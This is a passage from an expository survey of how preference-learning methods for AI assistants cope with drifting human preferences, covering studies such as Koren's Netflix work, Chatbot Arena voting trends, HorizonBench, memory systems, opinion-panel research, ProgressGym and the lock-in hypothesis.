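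Koren did use exponential decay in one place, the second recommender, which predicts a customer's rating of a film from the same customer's ratings of related films. The influence of each earlier rating fades at a rate that the system learns for that customer. But the decay applies only to the prediction. Training still gives every past rating equal weight, so the system can learn from an old rating that two films are related. Non-stationary DPO applies its discount to the training loss, which Koren argued against.

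The two studies reach opposite conclusions mainly because their data differ. In the hardest tests by Son and colleagues, every preference reversed at once, so the old labels were wrong. On Netflix, most old ratings were still partly right, and each customer had too few to discard any. Preferences between chatbot answers seem likely to resemble the Netflix case, because they will also usually change only in part.

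Developers can choose a discount factor by holding back their most recent comparisons, training on the rest with several factors, and seeing which one best predicts the held-back choices. Koren measured the effect of discounting in much the same way. The procedure doesn't require a variation budget or the date of a change, but repeated training runs are expensive for a large model.

### When the standard changes but the ranking doesn't

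In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. One explanation Koren considers is that Netflix had changed the descriptions attached to the stars. Ratings can evidently shift even when people still prefer the same films.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one, declare a tie or reject both as bad. The study used 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. For the same pair, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Over the whole period, voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time.

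A change in who voted does not fully explain this. Among voters who returned over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, though the researchers could track voters only by network address, which more than one person may share. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts made little difference. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

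The ranking of the models hardly moved. Among votes in 2024 that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points a month. Any steady change over the seven and a half months of 2024 data was therefore probably smaller than about two points. Changes in individual pairs of models could still have cancelled out. Voters' taste in style or length may also have shifted without affecting the totals, but the data did not include the text of the answers needed to check this.

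DPO learns only from the difference between two answers' scores, which stays the same if people raise the standard for both answers equally. On this evidence, developers who trained on Arena comparisons in 2024 would have gained little by discounting those from a few months earlier. Developers who trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have had more reason to discount older data, because the same answer would have earned more rejections in 2024 than in 2023.

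Even there, developers can correct old data instead of discounting it. For each model, Chen and colleagues used pairs that did not include it to estimate how much stricter voters had become each month, then subtracted this from the model's results. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Like Koren's terms for individual days, this correction keeps the old data usable. Whether developers should apply it depends on what they want to know. It helps them compare models across years, but if people's needs have really grown, an assistant should try to meet the new standard.

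*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports less reassuring results from a commercial system, whose developers retrained reward models as new batches of preference data arrived. On later batches they had not yet seen, the reward models predicted only 55–60% of choices correctly in one type of data and 50–55% in another, where guessing would give 50%. Changes in people's preferences may not fully explain the low accuracy, because the conversations and the language models may also have changed between batches, and some choices may have been too noisy for any model to predict. Adding a new batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch without reducing it on older ones, so the developers had no obvious reason to discard the old data.

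### Learning how fast evidence ages

Several recent systems learn from data how quickly different kinds of evidence go out of date. Most recommender systems compress a user's history into a single summary. REPAIR, a method introduced in *Not All Is Lost* (Chatterjee, Golhar and colleagues, 2026), corrects that summary using the system's records of the user's individual past actions, without changing the trained system.

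It weights those records by age using three curves. The first falls exponentially, at a separately learned rate for each of 128 patterns of behaviour. The second falls in a straight line and reaches zero around the start of the history. The third peaks at a learned age, so it can give the most weight to a burst of activity from some time ago. A single discount factor can't do this, because it always gives older evidence less weight than newer.

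The researchers tested REPAIR on films, news and shopping, with users who were not in the training data. For each user, it ranked the item they chose next among 499 others. The score is the average of 100 divided by the right item's rank, so ranking it first scores 100 points and ranking it second scores 50. REPAIR improved all twelve of the main recommender systems they tried. In one of them, it added 3.96 points on film data, while retraining only the part that produces the ranking added 0.19. Using all three curves together gave the best results in 11 of 12 comparisons.

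Koren's separation of long and short timescales therefore still works on modern systems, though these ranking tests measured only what people clicked, watched or bought next. The exponential curves also use the same learned rates for all users, even those with unusually changeable tastes, whereas Koren's second recommender had a separate rate for each customer.

How much recency matters also depends on the task. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a language model that draws on a user's earlier records and gives less weight to those that are older or further back in the sequence. Removing both adjustments clearly hurt performance when the model chose tags for films, but hurt it much less on a second task. *MATE* (2026) keeps separate memories for long-term preferences and short-term interests and adjusts the balance between them for each recommendation. A single discount factor for everything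 an assistant does will probably be wrong for some tasks.

*PEARL*, the method for choosing among language models' answers, raises uncertainty only where its predictions have failed, instead of discounting all older evidence. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that if 5 of a system's 128 internal features change, a uniform discount has to create about 25 times as much uncertainty as a selective one to make the system uncertain enough about those five to relearn them. In their tests, a discount factor of 0.999 per interaction did about as well as no forgetting, a factor of 0.99 scored 6 points below *PEARL*, and the best sliding window barely beat random choice.

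These tests support selective forgetting less directly than they appear to. The researchers reversed every rating for the users whose preferences changed. The drift was partial only because other users stayed the same, so the results can't show whether the method would preserve a user's preference for accuracy while updating that user's preference for length.

### Inferring current preferences from examples

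Retraining is slow, but a system might avoid it by inferring what someone wants from a few recent choices. Language models can already learn a new task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) applied this to reward models in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They trained a small network on comparisons from many people so that it could predict a new person's choices from that person's examples, without further training.

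For each example, the network computes the difference between the two answers' features, with a plus or minus sign set by which answer the person chose. It averages these signed differences and multiplies the average by a matrix learned in training to estimate how much the person cares about each feature.

The researchers prove that this leaves an error for some people even with unlimited examples, because choices become more consistent by smaller and smaller amounts as preferences grow stronger. If two answers differ by one point on a single feature, someone who gives that feature a weight of 1 picks the favoured answer 73% of the time, and someone who gives it a weight of 4 does so 98% of the time. The average signed difference is 0.46 for the first person and 0.96 for the second, so it only about doubles when the preference is four times as strong. A network that multiplies this average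 by the right number for the first person will estimate the second person's weight at 2.1 and predict 89% instead of 98%.

With enough varied comparisons from one person, ordinary logistic regression recovers the weights from the choices alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that nobody can correctly infer an unfamiliar person's preferences from examples of this kind if the examples include only the choices, but their proof applies only to a simple network that multiplies the average by fixed numbers.

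The researchers' remedy was to also give the network each person's response time, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In theory this removes the error, and in tests on artificial data and records of real human decisions it made predictions for new people much more accurate. When there are few examples, response times could help any method, because each one indicates how strong a preference is. They would be less reliable in everyday use, where a user may take a minute to choose because the decision was hard or because the phone rang.

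Putting examples of a person's choices in the prompt lets an assistant update at once, but a developer still has to decide how far back the examples should go. Using the last ten choices, for instance, is a sliding window of ten. The network also averages the examples with equal weight, so if the person's preference reversed after the fifth choice, the two halves cancel out and the person appears to have no preference.

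## A benchmark for assistants whose users change

Many current language models can read a user's entire history, so their developers don't have to choose how many recent examples to include. But the model then sees both old and new statements and has to work out which still hold. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this when an event has changed what a user wants and the user has never said so.

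### How much people's preferences moved

The benchmark's users are simulated, but Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 preferences, such as how much they liked competitive surroundings, on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also described something new they expected to happen in the next two weeks, picked six preferences related to it, and rated those too. The surveys produced 83,024 ratings.

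The researchers then looked at 470 events that had happened or were under way by the next survey. After 17.5% of them, two to five of the six related ratings had moved by at least three points. With a threshold of two points, the share was 45.7%.

The paper does not compare these figures with changes in preferences that no event had affected, although people rarely give the same ratings twice. If each rating had about a one-in-eight chance of moving three points at random, 17.5% of events would meet the criterion even if no preference had really changed. The 52 standing preferences could provide a comparison, since participants rated them at every survey. Cancelled events could provide a better one, because participants had picked six preferences for those too, but the analysis leaves them out.

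Independent slips don't fit the data perfectly. They would produce an average of 2.2 large moves in qualifying events, but the actual average was 2.6, so large moves tended to occur together. Real events could cause this, but so could a few careless participants. The sample was also unusual, since 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

Even if every move was real, any one related preference had only about an 8% chance of moving three points or more after an event that met the criterion. An assistant that assumed such a change after every event would usually be wrong.

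### One question from the benchmark

One of the simulated users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that its stories and images help, and asks for more. In October there is a fire at the restaurant, and in November she announces that she is running for city council. According to the benchmark's records, the campaign changes the kind of support she prefers from the assistant, from stories to a step-by-step plan. By design, users in the benchmark mention such events but not their new preferences. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt".

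The model under test receives the whole history, about 370,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and five possible replies. One is a story, one is a three-step plan for the debate, and the others offer reflective questions, quick tips or sympathy. All five suit the situation, but only the plan counts as correct. A model that relies on the history from September and doesn't account for the campaign will pick the story.

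The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users, and 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. Three language models wrote the conversations from a detailed record of each user's preferences, so the researchers know when and why each change happened.

However, the correct answer depends on a language model's prediction of how a campaign affects people. To check such predictions, Li and colleagues gave three annotators 60 questions, each with the old preference and what the user had said about the event. The majority picked the recorded new preference from five options 86.7% of the time. The changes are therefore ones that people would expect, though this doesn't show that real people change in these ways.

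The replies are less reliable. Two language models, reading them one at a time, each identified the intended preference in only about 82% of them. In an earlier version of the paper, the "correct" reply to Mei Ling was a pep talk about the Liberty Bell with no steps.

### Scores below random guessing

Li and colleagues tested 25 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% that random guessing would give.

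These low scores result from the way the researchers chose the questions. They gave 45,006 questions to five language models without the full history and kept only those that all five got wrong, which left 9.4%. When the correct reply is also the one that looks best to someone who knows nothing about the user, the five models tend to find it, and the researchers drop the question. In most of the remaining questions, the best-looking reply is wrong, so a model that goes by appearances does worse than one that picks at random. When the researchers required only three wrong answers out of five, average accuracy was 11.9 points higher. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how often an assistant would satisfy real users, and comparisons within the benchmark are more informative.

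All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. On changed preferences, the outdated reply made up 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

These results only weakly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that models fail to update their information about a user. Outdated replies in excess of the 25% baseline make up about 3% of all answers to questions about changed preferences. Almost all of that excess comes from the questions written by one language model, OpenAI's o3, where the outdated share was 38.2%. In the other two sets, which contain 77% of the questions, it was 25.7% and 24.6%. The baseline is also doubtful, because a reply that once suited the user may look more plausible than alternatives that never did. Most errors must have another cause, since average accuracy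 was 27.9% even on preferences that had not changed.

A test on shorter histories supports the researchers better. In these histories, the preference had last come up within the previous two weeks instead of at least a month earlier. Models did slightly better than before on unchanged preferences, but the gap between unchanged and changed preferences widened to 5.7 points, and outdated replies rose to 47.7% of errors.

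### When the user states the change

The researchers also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They varied what the models could read.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
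| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

The relevant conversations typically came to 5,300 tokens, compared with 117,000 for the full history. Neither model did better with the shorter text, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised the two models' scores by 22 and 11 points.

GPT-6 Astra clearly made many of its errors because it failed to infer the change. An unrelated sentence about clearing out an email inbox, used in place of the one stating the change, made almost no difference to its score. The same sentence raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 4.6 points, so part of its 11-point gain may have nothing to do with the stated preference. GPT-6 Astra also missed half the questions even after the user had stated the change. It may have trouble matching replies to a preference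 it knows about, and some of the replies may not express the intended preference clearly enough.

### Why search and memory tools did not help

Developers often give an assistant a search tool so that it doesn't have to read the whole history. Li and colleagues tried this with five of the original models on all 2,484 questions about changed preferences. They used one search that matched words and two that matched meanings, each returning ten messages from the history. Every model did worse with search than with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 42%.

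The word search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. An event and the preference it changes often have no words in common. When Mei Ling announces her campaign, she has no reason to mention stories or plans, so a search for how she likes the assistant to encourage her is unlikely to find the announcement. Similarly, *STALE* (2026) describes a user whose leg injury makes an earlier memory about cycling to work out of date without contradicting it. Changes are easier to catch when users state them, as when a user in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) says they have grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films.

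Tools that write memories as conversations arrive, such as Mem0, did not solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0 and 19.3% when it read the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did worse with their own notes than with the conversations, although the researchers had told them to record which preferences changed and why.

*DynamicMem* (2026), a benchmark that simulates 15 months of a user's life across 16 apps, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. More than 93% of failures came from what the memory system supplied, not from the model that used it. Both findings can be true because when the history contains the answer, the main risk is that the memory system loses it, but when the answer has to be inferred from an event, even a perfect memory can supply only the event. None of the five memory systems tested could both keep facts that stayed true and replace those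 that changed. Whatever protected stable facts also tended to block updates, as a learning rate that is too low does.

*TransMem* (2026) proposes storing each preference change as a record of the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date. When several messages on a familiar topic mention unfamiliar things, a language model compares the messages with older facts and writes a record if it finds a change. To answer a question, the system looks up relevant facts, then follows links from them to the records.

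This method scored 1.8 to 4.8 points higher overall than the best competing memory system on a benchmark called PersonaMem. But on questions about how a preference had evolved, it led by at most 1.4 points and fell behind in one of four comparisons. A record would help Mei Ling's assistant only if a language model had already inferred from the campaign that she now wanted plans, and the note-taking test suggests that this inference is the hard part.

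### What an event should do to the learning rate

A Kalman filter gets no prediction error from Mei Ling's announcement, because the announcement is not an observation of how she likes the assistant to support her. Even a learning rate of 1 would not change the estimate. Li and colleagues' results include a crude test of fast forgetting, in which models received only the ten most recent messages. All five models did worse on changed preferences than with the full history, but ten messages out of thousands would rarely include anything relevant.

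An event can still affect how fast the assistant should learn afterwards, because the filter can add extra volatility for that step, as it does after a long absence. As a rough estimate from the human data, an 8% chance of a move that averages 3.6 points adds about 1 to the variance. For the calm user from the earlier examples, with a stochasticity of 1 on the same scale, this would raise the learning rate for the next observation from 0.095 to about 0.53. If half of the recorded moves were noise, the rate would be about 0.38. The assistant can make this adjustment without knowing how preferences have changed, as long as it knows which ones the event might affect.

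But a higher learning rate doesn't help until the user provides new evidence. In 109 of the 200 questions, the event was the only sign of the change. GPT-6 Astra got 20.2% of these right, compared with 35.2% when a later conversation had also expressed the new preference. Gemini 4 Argon's scores were 51.4% and 65.9%. With only an event to go on, the assistant has to infer the new preference or ask. It could ask Mei Ling whether she wants a story or a plan.

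An assistant can also experiment by occasionally offering a plan to someone who has always liked stories. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that, under their assumptions, no fixed rate of experimenting is best both for stable users and for users whose preferences have changed. Their method experiments more with users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly. When nobody's preferences changed, it scored 0.3 points below a method that never experimented, a difference that could be due to chance. However, it would experiment more with Mei Ling only after a story had disappointed her. An assistant that recognised the importance of the campaign could do so sooner.

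### Learning only from surprising texts

Other systems try to separate drift from noise in the evidence that users do provide. *SPRInG*, the method for adapting a language model to an individual user, learns from only some of what the user writes. For each new text, it compares the general model with the version already adapted to that user:

drift score = (L_general − L_adapted) + L_general

Here L is the average log probability that a model gives to each token of the text. The part in brackets is high when the text is less probable under the adapted model than under the general one, which suggests that the user is doing something new. The last term lowers the score of texts that are improbable under any model, such as gibberish.

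Suppose the general model gives a text an L of −2. If the adapted model gives it −1.5, the text is typical of the user and scores −2.5. If the adapted model gives it −2.5, the text is new for this user and scores −1.5. Gibberish that gets −6 from the general model and −7 from the adapted model scores −5. After each period, the method updates the adapted model on the 30% of texts with the highest scores. It also stores up to 50 examples that the updated model still predicts badly, and uses them when a new request resembles one.

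The researchers tested this on abstracts by 100 scientists and product reviews by 100 Amazon customers, in the order they were written. They measured how many words the model's text shared with the person's own. *SPRInG* scored 0.350 on abstracts and 0.326 on reviews, compared with 0.337 and 0.312 for the best competing methods.

To isolate the effect of choosing texts, they also ran the adapted model without the stored examples.

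| Texts used for updating | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| A random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| The 30% with the highest drift scores | 0.324 | 0.313 |

For reviews, choosing texts at random worked almost as well as using the drift score. For abstracts, half of the improvement came from learning from fewer texts.

The drift score also doesn't distinguish a lasting change from a well-written exception. If someone who always reviews novels buys a drill as a present, their review of it may score as high as the first review by someone who has taken up carpentry. Because the share is fixed, the method learns from 30% of the texts even when nothing has changed. The researchers acknowledge the risk of "false drift" and report further tests in which the method coped reasonably well with noisier histories and abrupt changes.

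### Keeping several explanations open

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to the particle filter in the bird experiments. Its system keeps five descriptions of what the user may want, such as "prefers concise implementation details", and gives each a weight. When the user chooses between replies, a language model estimates how much someone who fitted each description would like each reply. The Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options, turns these estimates into the probability of the user's choice under each description, and the system multiplies each description's weight by its probability. The system skips greetings, typos and other messages that reveal no preference.

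At the end of a session, the system merges the weights into a long-term memory:

new memory weight = (1 − a) × old memory weight + a × session weight

a = (1 − e^(−n)) × √(1 − H)

Here a works as a learning rate, and n is the number of informative turns in the session. H measures how evenly the weights are spread, from 0 when one description has all the weight to 1 when all five are equal. After five informative turns, a is 0.84 if the leading description has 90% of the weight and 0.25 if it has 40%, with the other four sharing the rest equally. If all five have equal weight, a is 0.

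Under the rule, the system sensibly learns little from an ambiguous session. But the rule doesn't account for volatility, so the learning rate would be high if a user chose long answers for a week before a deadline. The system stores preferences by topic, so those choices should mostly affect requests about similar subjects. Within that topic, one clear session can still outweigh everything the system learned before.

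Shen and colleagues tested the system on 50 real users and 50 simulated ones. After 20 turns, it correctly predicted 61% of the real users' choices and 38% of the simulated users', compared with 54% and 30% for the best alternatives. These averages don't separate users whose preferences had changed from those whose hadn't, so the advantage may come mainly from learning stable preferences faster.

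### Changes of opinion

Users may change their minds because of new information or because the assistant has talked them into it. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this distinction. It contains 2,400 histories, partly written by people and partly generated, about health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions, the user sees new evidence and changes position. In others, the conversation leans toward another view but offers no evidence, and the user's position is meant to stay the same. After each session, the model under test estimates the user's position on several scales from −1 to 1.

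One measure, belief revision accuracy, is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the size of the true change. If a user moves from 0.2 to 0.6 and the model moves its estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, the model scores 0.75. If the model had the old position right, its score is the fraction of the change that it followed, much like a learning rate. With access to relevant earlier sessions, two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.83 and 0.74. On average, this access raised the seven models' scores by 0.09 but hardly affected their resistance to drift.

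Myakala and colleagues report that models that follow real changes well are bad at resisting drift. The evidence for this trade-off is poor. Their drift measure compares the direction in which the model's estimate moved with the direction in which the user's position moved. In the sessions it covers, the user's position isn't supposed to move, and when it doesn't, the formula gives every model a perfect score, so the reported differences must come from small movements in the annotators' ratings. Even if we accept the scores, the two abilities tend to go together across the seven models, with a correlation of about 0.5 and GPT-4o as the main exception.

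The models also only read finished transcripts, so they could not persuade the users of anything. The benchmark can still test whether a model changes its estimate of the user without good reason, which is a form of mistaking noise for change.

Another of its measures, the evidence sensitivity index, does this more directly. It is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate moved noticeably, minus the same share for sessions without evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42. A model that moved its estimate noticeably in every session would score 0, even though it might follow real changes closely.

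## Tracking changes in public opinion

A personal assistant can ask its user what has changed, but developers who train one model for a whole society have to rely on surveys and ratings. Son and colleagues only imitated a shift in public opinion, using another country's survey answers to relabel comparisons. Real shifts can be very large. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Either many adults had changed their minds, or younger people with different views had replaced them. How fast a model should update depends partly on which of these usually happens.

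### Do people's answers change for good?

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compare two models of how a person's answers to the same question vary over time. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change lasts until something else changes it. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and their answers depart from it only temporarily.

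Telling the two apart takes at least three surveys. The GSS questioned the same adults three times, about two years apart, and Kiley and Vaisey used the first two answers to predict the third:

expected third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

Here α is a constant, and β measures consistency. β is 0 if people answer at random and approaches 1 if their earlier answers predict the third one well. The test depends on φ, the share of the weight that goes to the second answer. If people have fixed baselines, the first two answers are equally good evidence of them, and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer already contains everything useful in the first, and φ approaches 1. For each question, the researchers fitted the formula with φ free and with φ fixed at 0.5, then compared the two versions using a criterion that rewards accuracy and penalizes the extra free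 parameter.

Of the 183 items tested from 2006 to 2014, 75 fit the version with fixed baselines better, so they showed no evidence of lasting change. The other 108 showed some, but usually very little, and most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. With fixed baselines, about half of them, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, made a lasting change. The number is probably about twice that. The 129 is half of all 257 people, including those who really changed their minds, so it would take about 37 lasting changes to produce an excess of 18, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

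Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, in years when leading politicians were changing their own positions. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ, but the president had changed between surveys, so people were judging someone new. Where updating differed clearly by age, people aged 30 or under usually updated more.

The test has two weaknesses that matter for a value learner. It can't detect a shift that moves everyone by the same amount, because the constant α absorbs it. Noise also pulls φ toward 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, so a result that looks like stability can be compatible with quite a lot of slow drift. Suppose that noise makes up a third of the variation in answers and that everyone's true view drifts a little at random. A φ of 0.55 then implies that the variance of the drift over two years is about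 7% of the variance between people's true views. A Kalman filter that tracked one of these people through the surveys would have a long-run learning rate of 0.32, and the weight it gave to each answer would halve in less than four years.

### Replies and larger datasets

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They also analysed each of the three GSS panels separately, which gave 536 combinations of item and panel. Only three items showed lasting change in every panel: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar.

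The main challenge came from *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023), which used panels from five countries, including some panels that had followed people for decades. Lersch's model lets each person's answers change at their own constant rate over the years.

| Study | What it tested | No lasting change | Some lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiley and Vaisey | 183 items | 41% | 59% |
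| Vaisey and Kiley | 536 combinations of item and panel | 71% | 16% |
| Lersch | 428 items | 26% | 69% |

In the second and third rows, the remaining cases were inconclusive.

In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that these percentages conflict mainly because they depend on whether any change is detectable, which varies with panel length, sample size and statistical method. They instead measured the amount of change in 609 items from seven panels. After excluding short-lived fluctuations and errors, they divided the variation in answers into lasting differences between people and changes within people during the panel. Change accounted for 9.4% of this variation for the median item and no more than 26% for any item. These figures cover only straight-line change over time, so someone who spent five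 years moving in one direction and five years moving back would count as stable.

These studies suggest that an assistant serving one person should update its estimate of that person's moral and political views slowly. A single unusual answer, especially from someone over 30, is weak evidence of a lasting change. A model that serves the public also has to account for changes in the makeup of the population.

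### How a population can change when nobody does

Public opinion can shift through generational replacement, as older people die and younger people with different views become adults. The table shows an invented population in which nobody changes their mind. It has six age groups of equal size, and each new generation supports a policy more than the one before it.

| Age | Support now | Support in ten years |
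|---|---|---|
| 18–27 | 70% | 80% |
| 28–37 | 60% | 70% |
| 38–47 | 50% | 60% |
| 48–57 | 40% | 50% |
| 58–67 | 30% | 40% |
| 68–77 | 20% | 30% |
| All adults | 45% | 55% |

Support rises by a point a year, although everyone alive throughout gives the same answer at the end as at the beginning. A developer who learned only from a fixed group of long-standing users would miss the change.

Both processes occur in real populations. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that many Americans changed their minds about gay marriage, while support for legal marijuana rose mainly through replacement. *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) analyzed 56 survey questions from eight countries, asked between 1981 and 2020. It compared a model that predicted people's answers from their year of birth alone with one that also let each generation's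 average change over time. If the second model is hardly better, replacement explains most of the change. This was more often the case for topics that people find hard to discuss. One possible reason is that people who avoid a topic rarely hear anything that might change their minds. However, the surveys questioned different people each time, so individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

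### When the raters change

A change in who gives feedback can look just like a change in values. Suppose the raters for a language model match the invented population this year, so 45% of them support the policy. Next year the developer recruits through a different website, and three quarters of the raters are under 38. Support among raters rises to 57.5%, a bigger increase than ten years of generational replacement would produce. Yet nobody has changed their mind, and the population is almost the same.

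The developer can correct for an age imbalance among raters by weighting each age group by its share of the population. But weighting works only for characteristics the developer has recorded, and people who volunteer to rate chatbots may differ from others of the same age in ways nobody has measured.

If changes in who responds are ignored, the Kalman filter favours fast updating for large populations. When a developer surveys 10,000 representative people a year, individual moods and slips largely cancel out, and the sampling error of the average is only about half a percentage point. If true opinion typically moves by one point a year, the long-run learning rate is 0.83. If changes in who responds add a typical error of five points that varies independently from year to year, the right rate falls to 0.18. Adding more respondents of the same kind would not raise the rate much. If respondents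 become younger and stay younger, no learning rate can correct the error, because the resulting shift lasts just as a real change in opinion would.

### Following and predicting moral change

A developer with good data on public values could train a model to match them, or try to predict how they will change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built a framework for testing both approaches. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st and used them as stand-ins for the people of the time. To compare values, they asked the models 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews and condensed the answers into a profile of 19 numbers. Two profiles have a similarity of 1 if they point in exactly the same direction.

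The AI system under test receives preferences from one century after another and retrains each time. There are three tasks:

- Follow: the system should match the values of the current century.
- Predict: the system should also come close to the values of later centuries, which it has not yet seen.
- Co-evolve: the stand-ins also learn from the system's outputs, and the score measures how close they come to the later values in the historical record.

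The simplest method trains on the latest century's preferences. The alternatives extend the trend in the preference labels one or two centuries ahead and train on the result. These are the scores with direct preference optimization, when each round of training on the first two tasks builds on the last:

| Method | Follow | Predict | Co-evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the latest preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
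| Extend the trend one century | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extend the trend two centuries | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Training on the latest preferences did best even at prediction, while the longer extrapolation led only on the third task. As printed, the formula for the one-century extrapolation repeats the latest labels, which would make it identical to training on the latest preferences. The training method often made a bigger difference than the choice between these approaches. With RLHF, one version of the one-century extrapolation scored only 0.58 on the first task.

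Qiu and colleagues describe their results as exploratory. They found that the stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Nearly all the texts are in English. Because each step spans a century, the results give a developer little help in deciding what to do next month.

The scoring of the second and third tasks rewards a system for approaching whatever values came later, although the researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. Trends can also reverse. American support for same-sex marriage grew for more than two decades and stood at 71% in 2022 and 2023, but it was about 65% in May 2026, according to The Journal's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows*. A model that extended the trend in 2023 would have moved in the opposite direction from public opinion for the next three years.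 Forecasting opinion cannot establish whether the public or the model would then have been morally wrong.

### When the public learns from the model

So far we have treated public opinion as independent of the model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model learns its views from people who learn theirs from the model.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and a group of users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. At each step, users receive new evidence of their own. The AI system combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and announces the result. Each user then gives the announcement a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting a report as much as one's own evidence. The users treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

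Whether this does lasting damage depends on a simple product:

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

This is the factor by which confidence grows or shrinks each time it passes from the users to the AI system and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so the returned confidence fades and everyone eventually learns the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, so the returned confidence grows exponentially while each step adds only the same small amount of new evidence. Early errors then determine the outcome, and the users' learning rate for their own new evidence falls toward zero.

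The low threshold of 0.1 depends on the AI system adding up its users' confidence. If a developer gave each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI system more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model is also limited to facts. On questions of value, there may be no true answer for the group to miss, though the group could still lose the ability to change its mind.

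The researchers then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In every round, each copy consulted an "authority", the same model with access to everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. The loop can therefore produce agreement on an extreme view, but the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority, and the copies received no new evidence from outside.

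For evidence about real people, they analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and ChatGPT models on a public website, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model.

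Because different people may have used the website after each switch, the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users. Variety fell on all six measures after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was borderline (p = 0.07). The measures also record only which concepts people mention, and users who all discuss abortion may disagree about it completely. The data therefore give reason to look for a feedback loop, but they are much weaker evidence that one is fixing people's values in place.

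### How often developers revise their rules

Developers also shape a model's values through written rules that they revise by hand, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's public archive of the Model Spec starts with the second release, on 12 February 2025, and Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* links to a version from 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 December 2025, and a later edition of the notes records another on 18 August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a further update on 29 October 2026. That makes at least five versions in less than 21 months.

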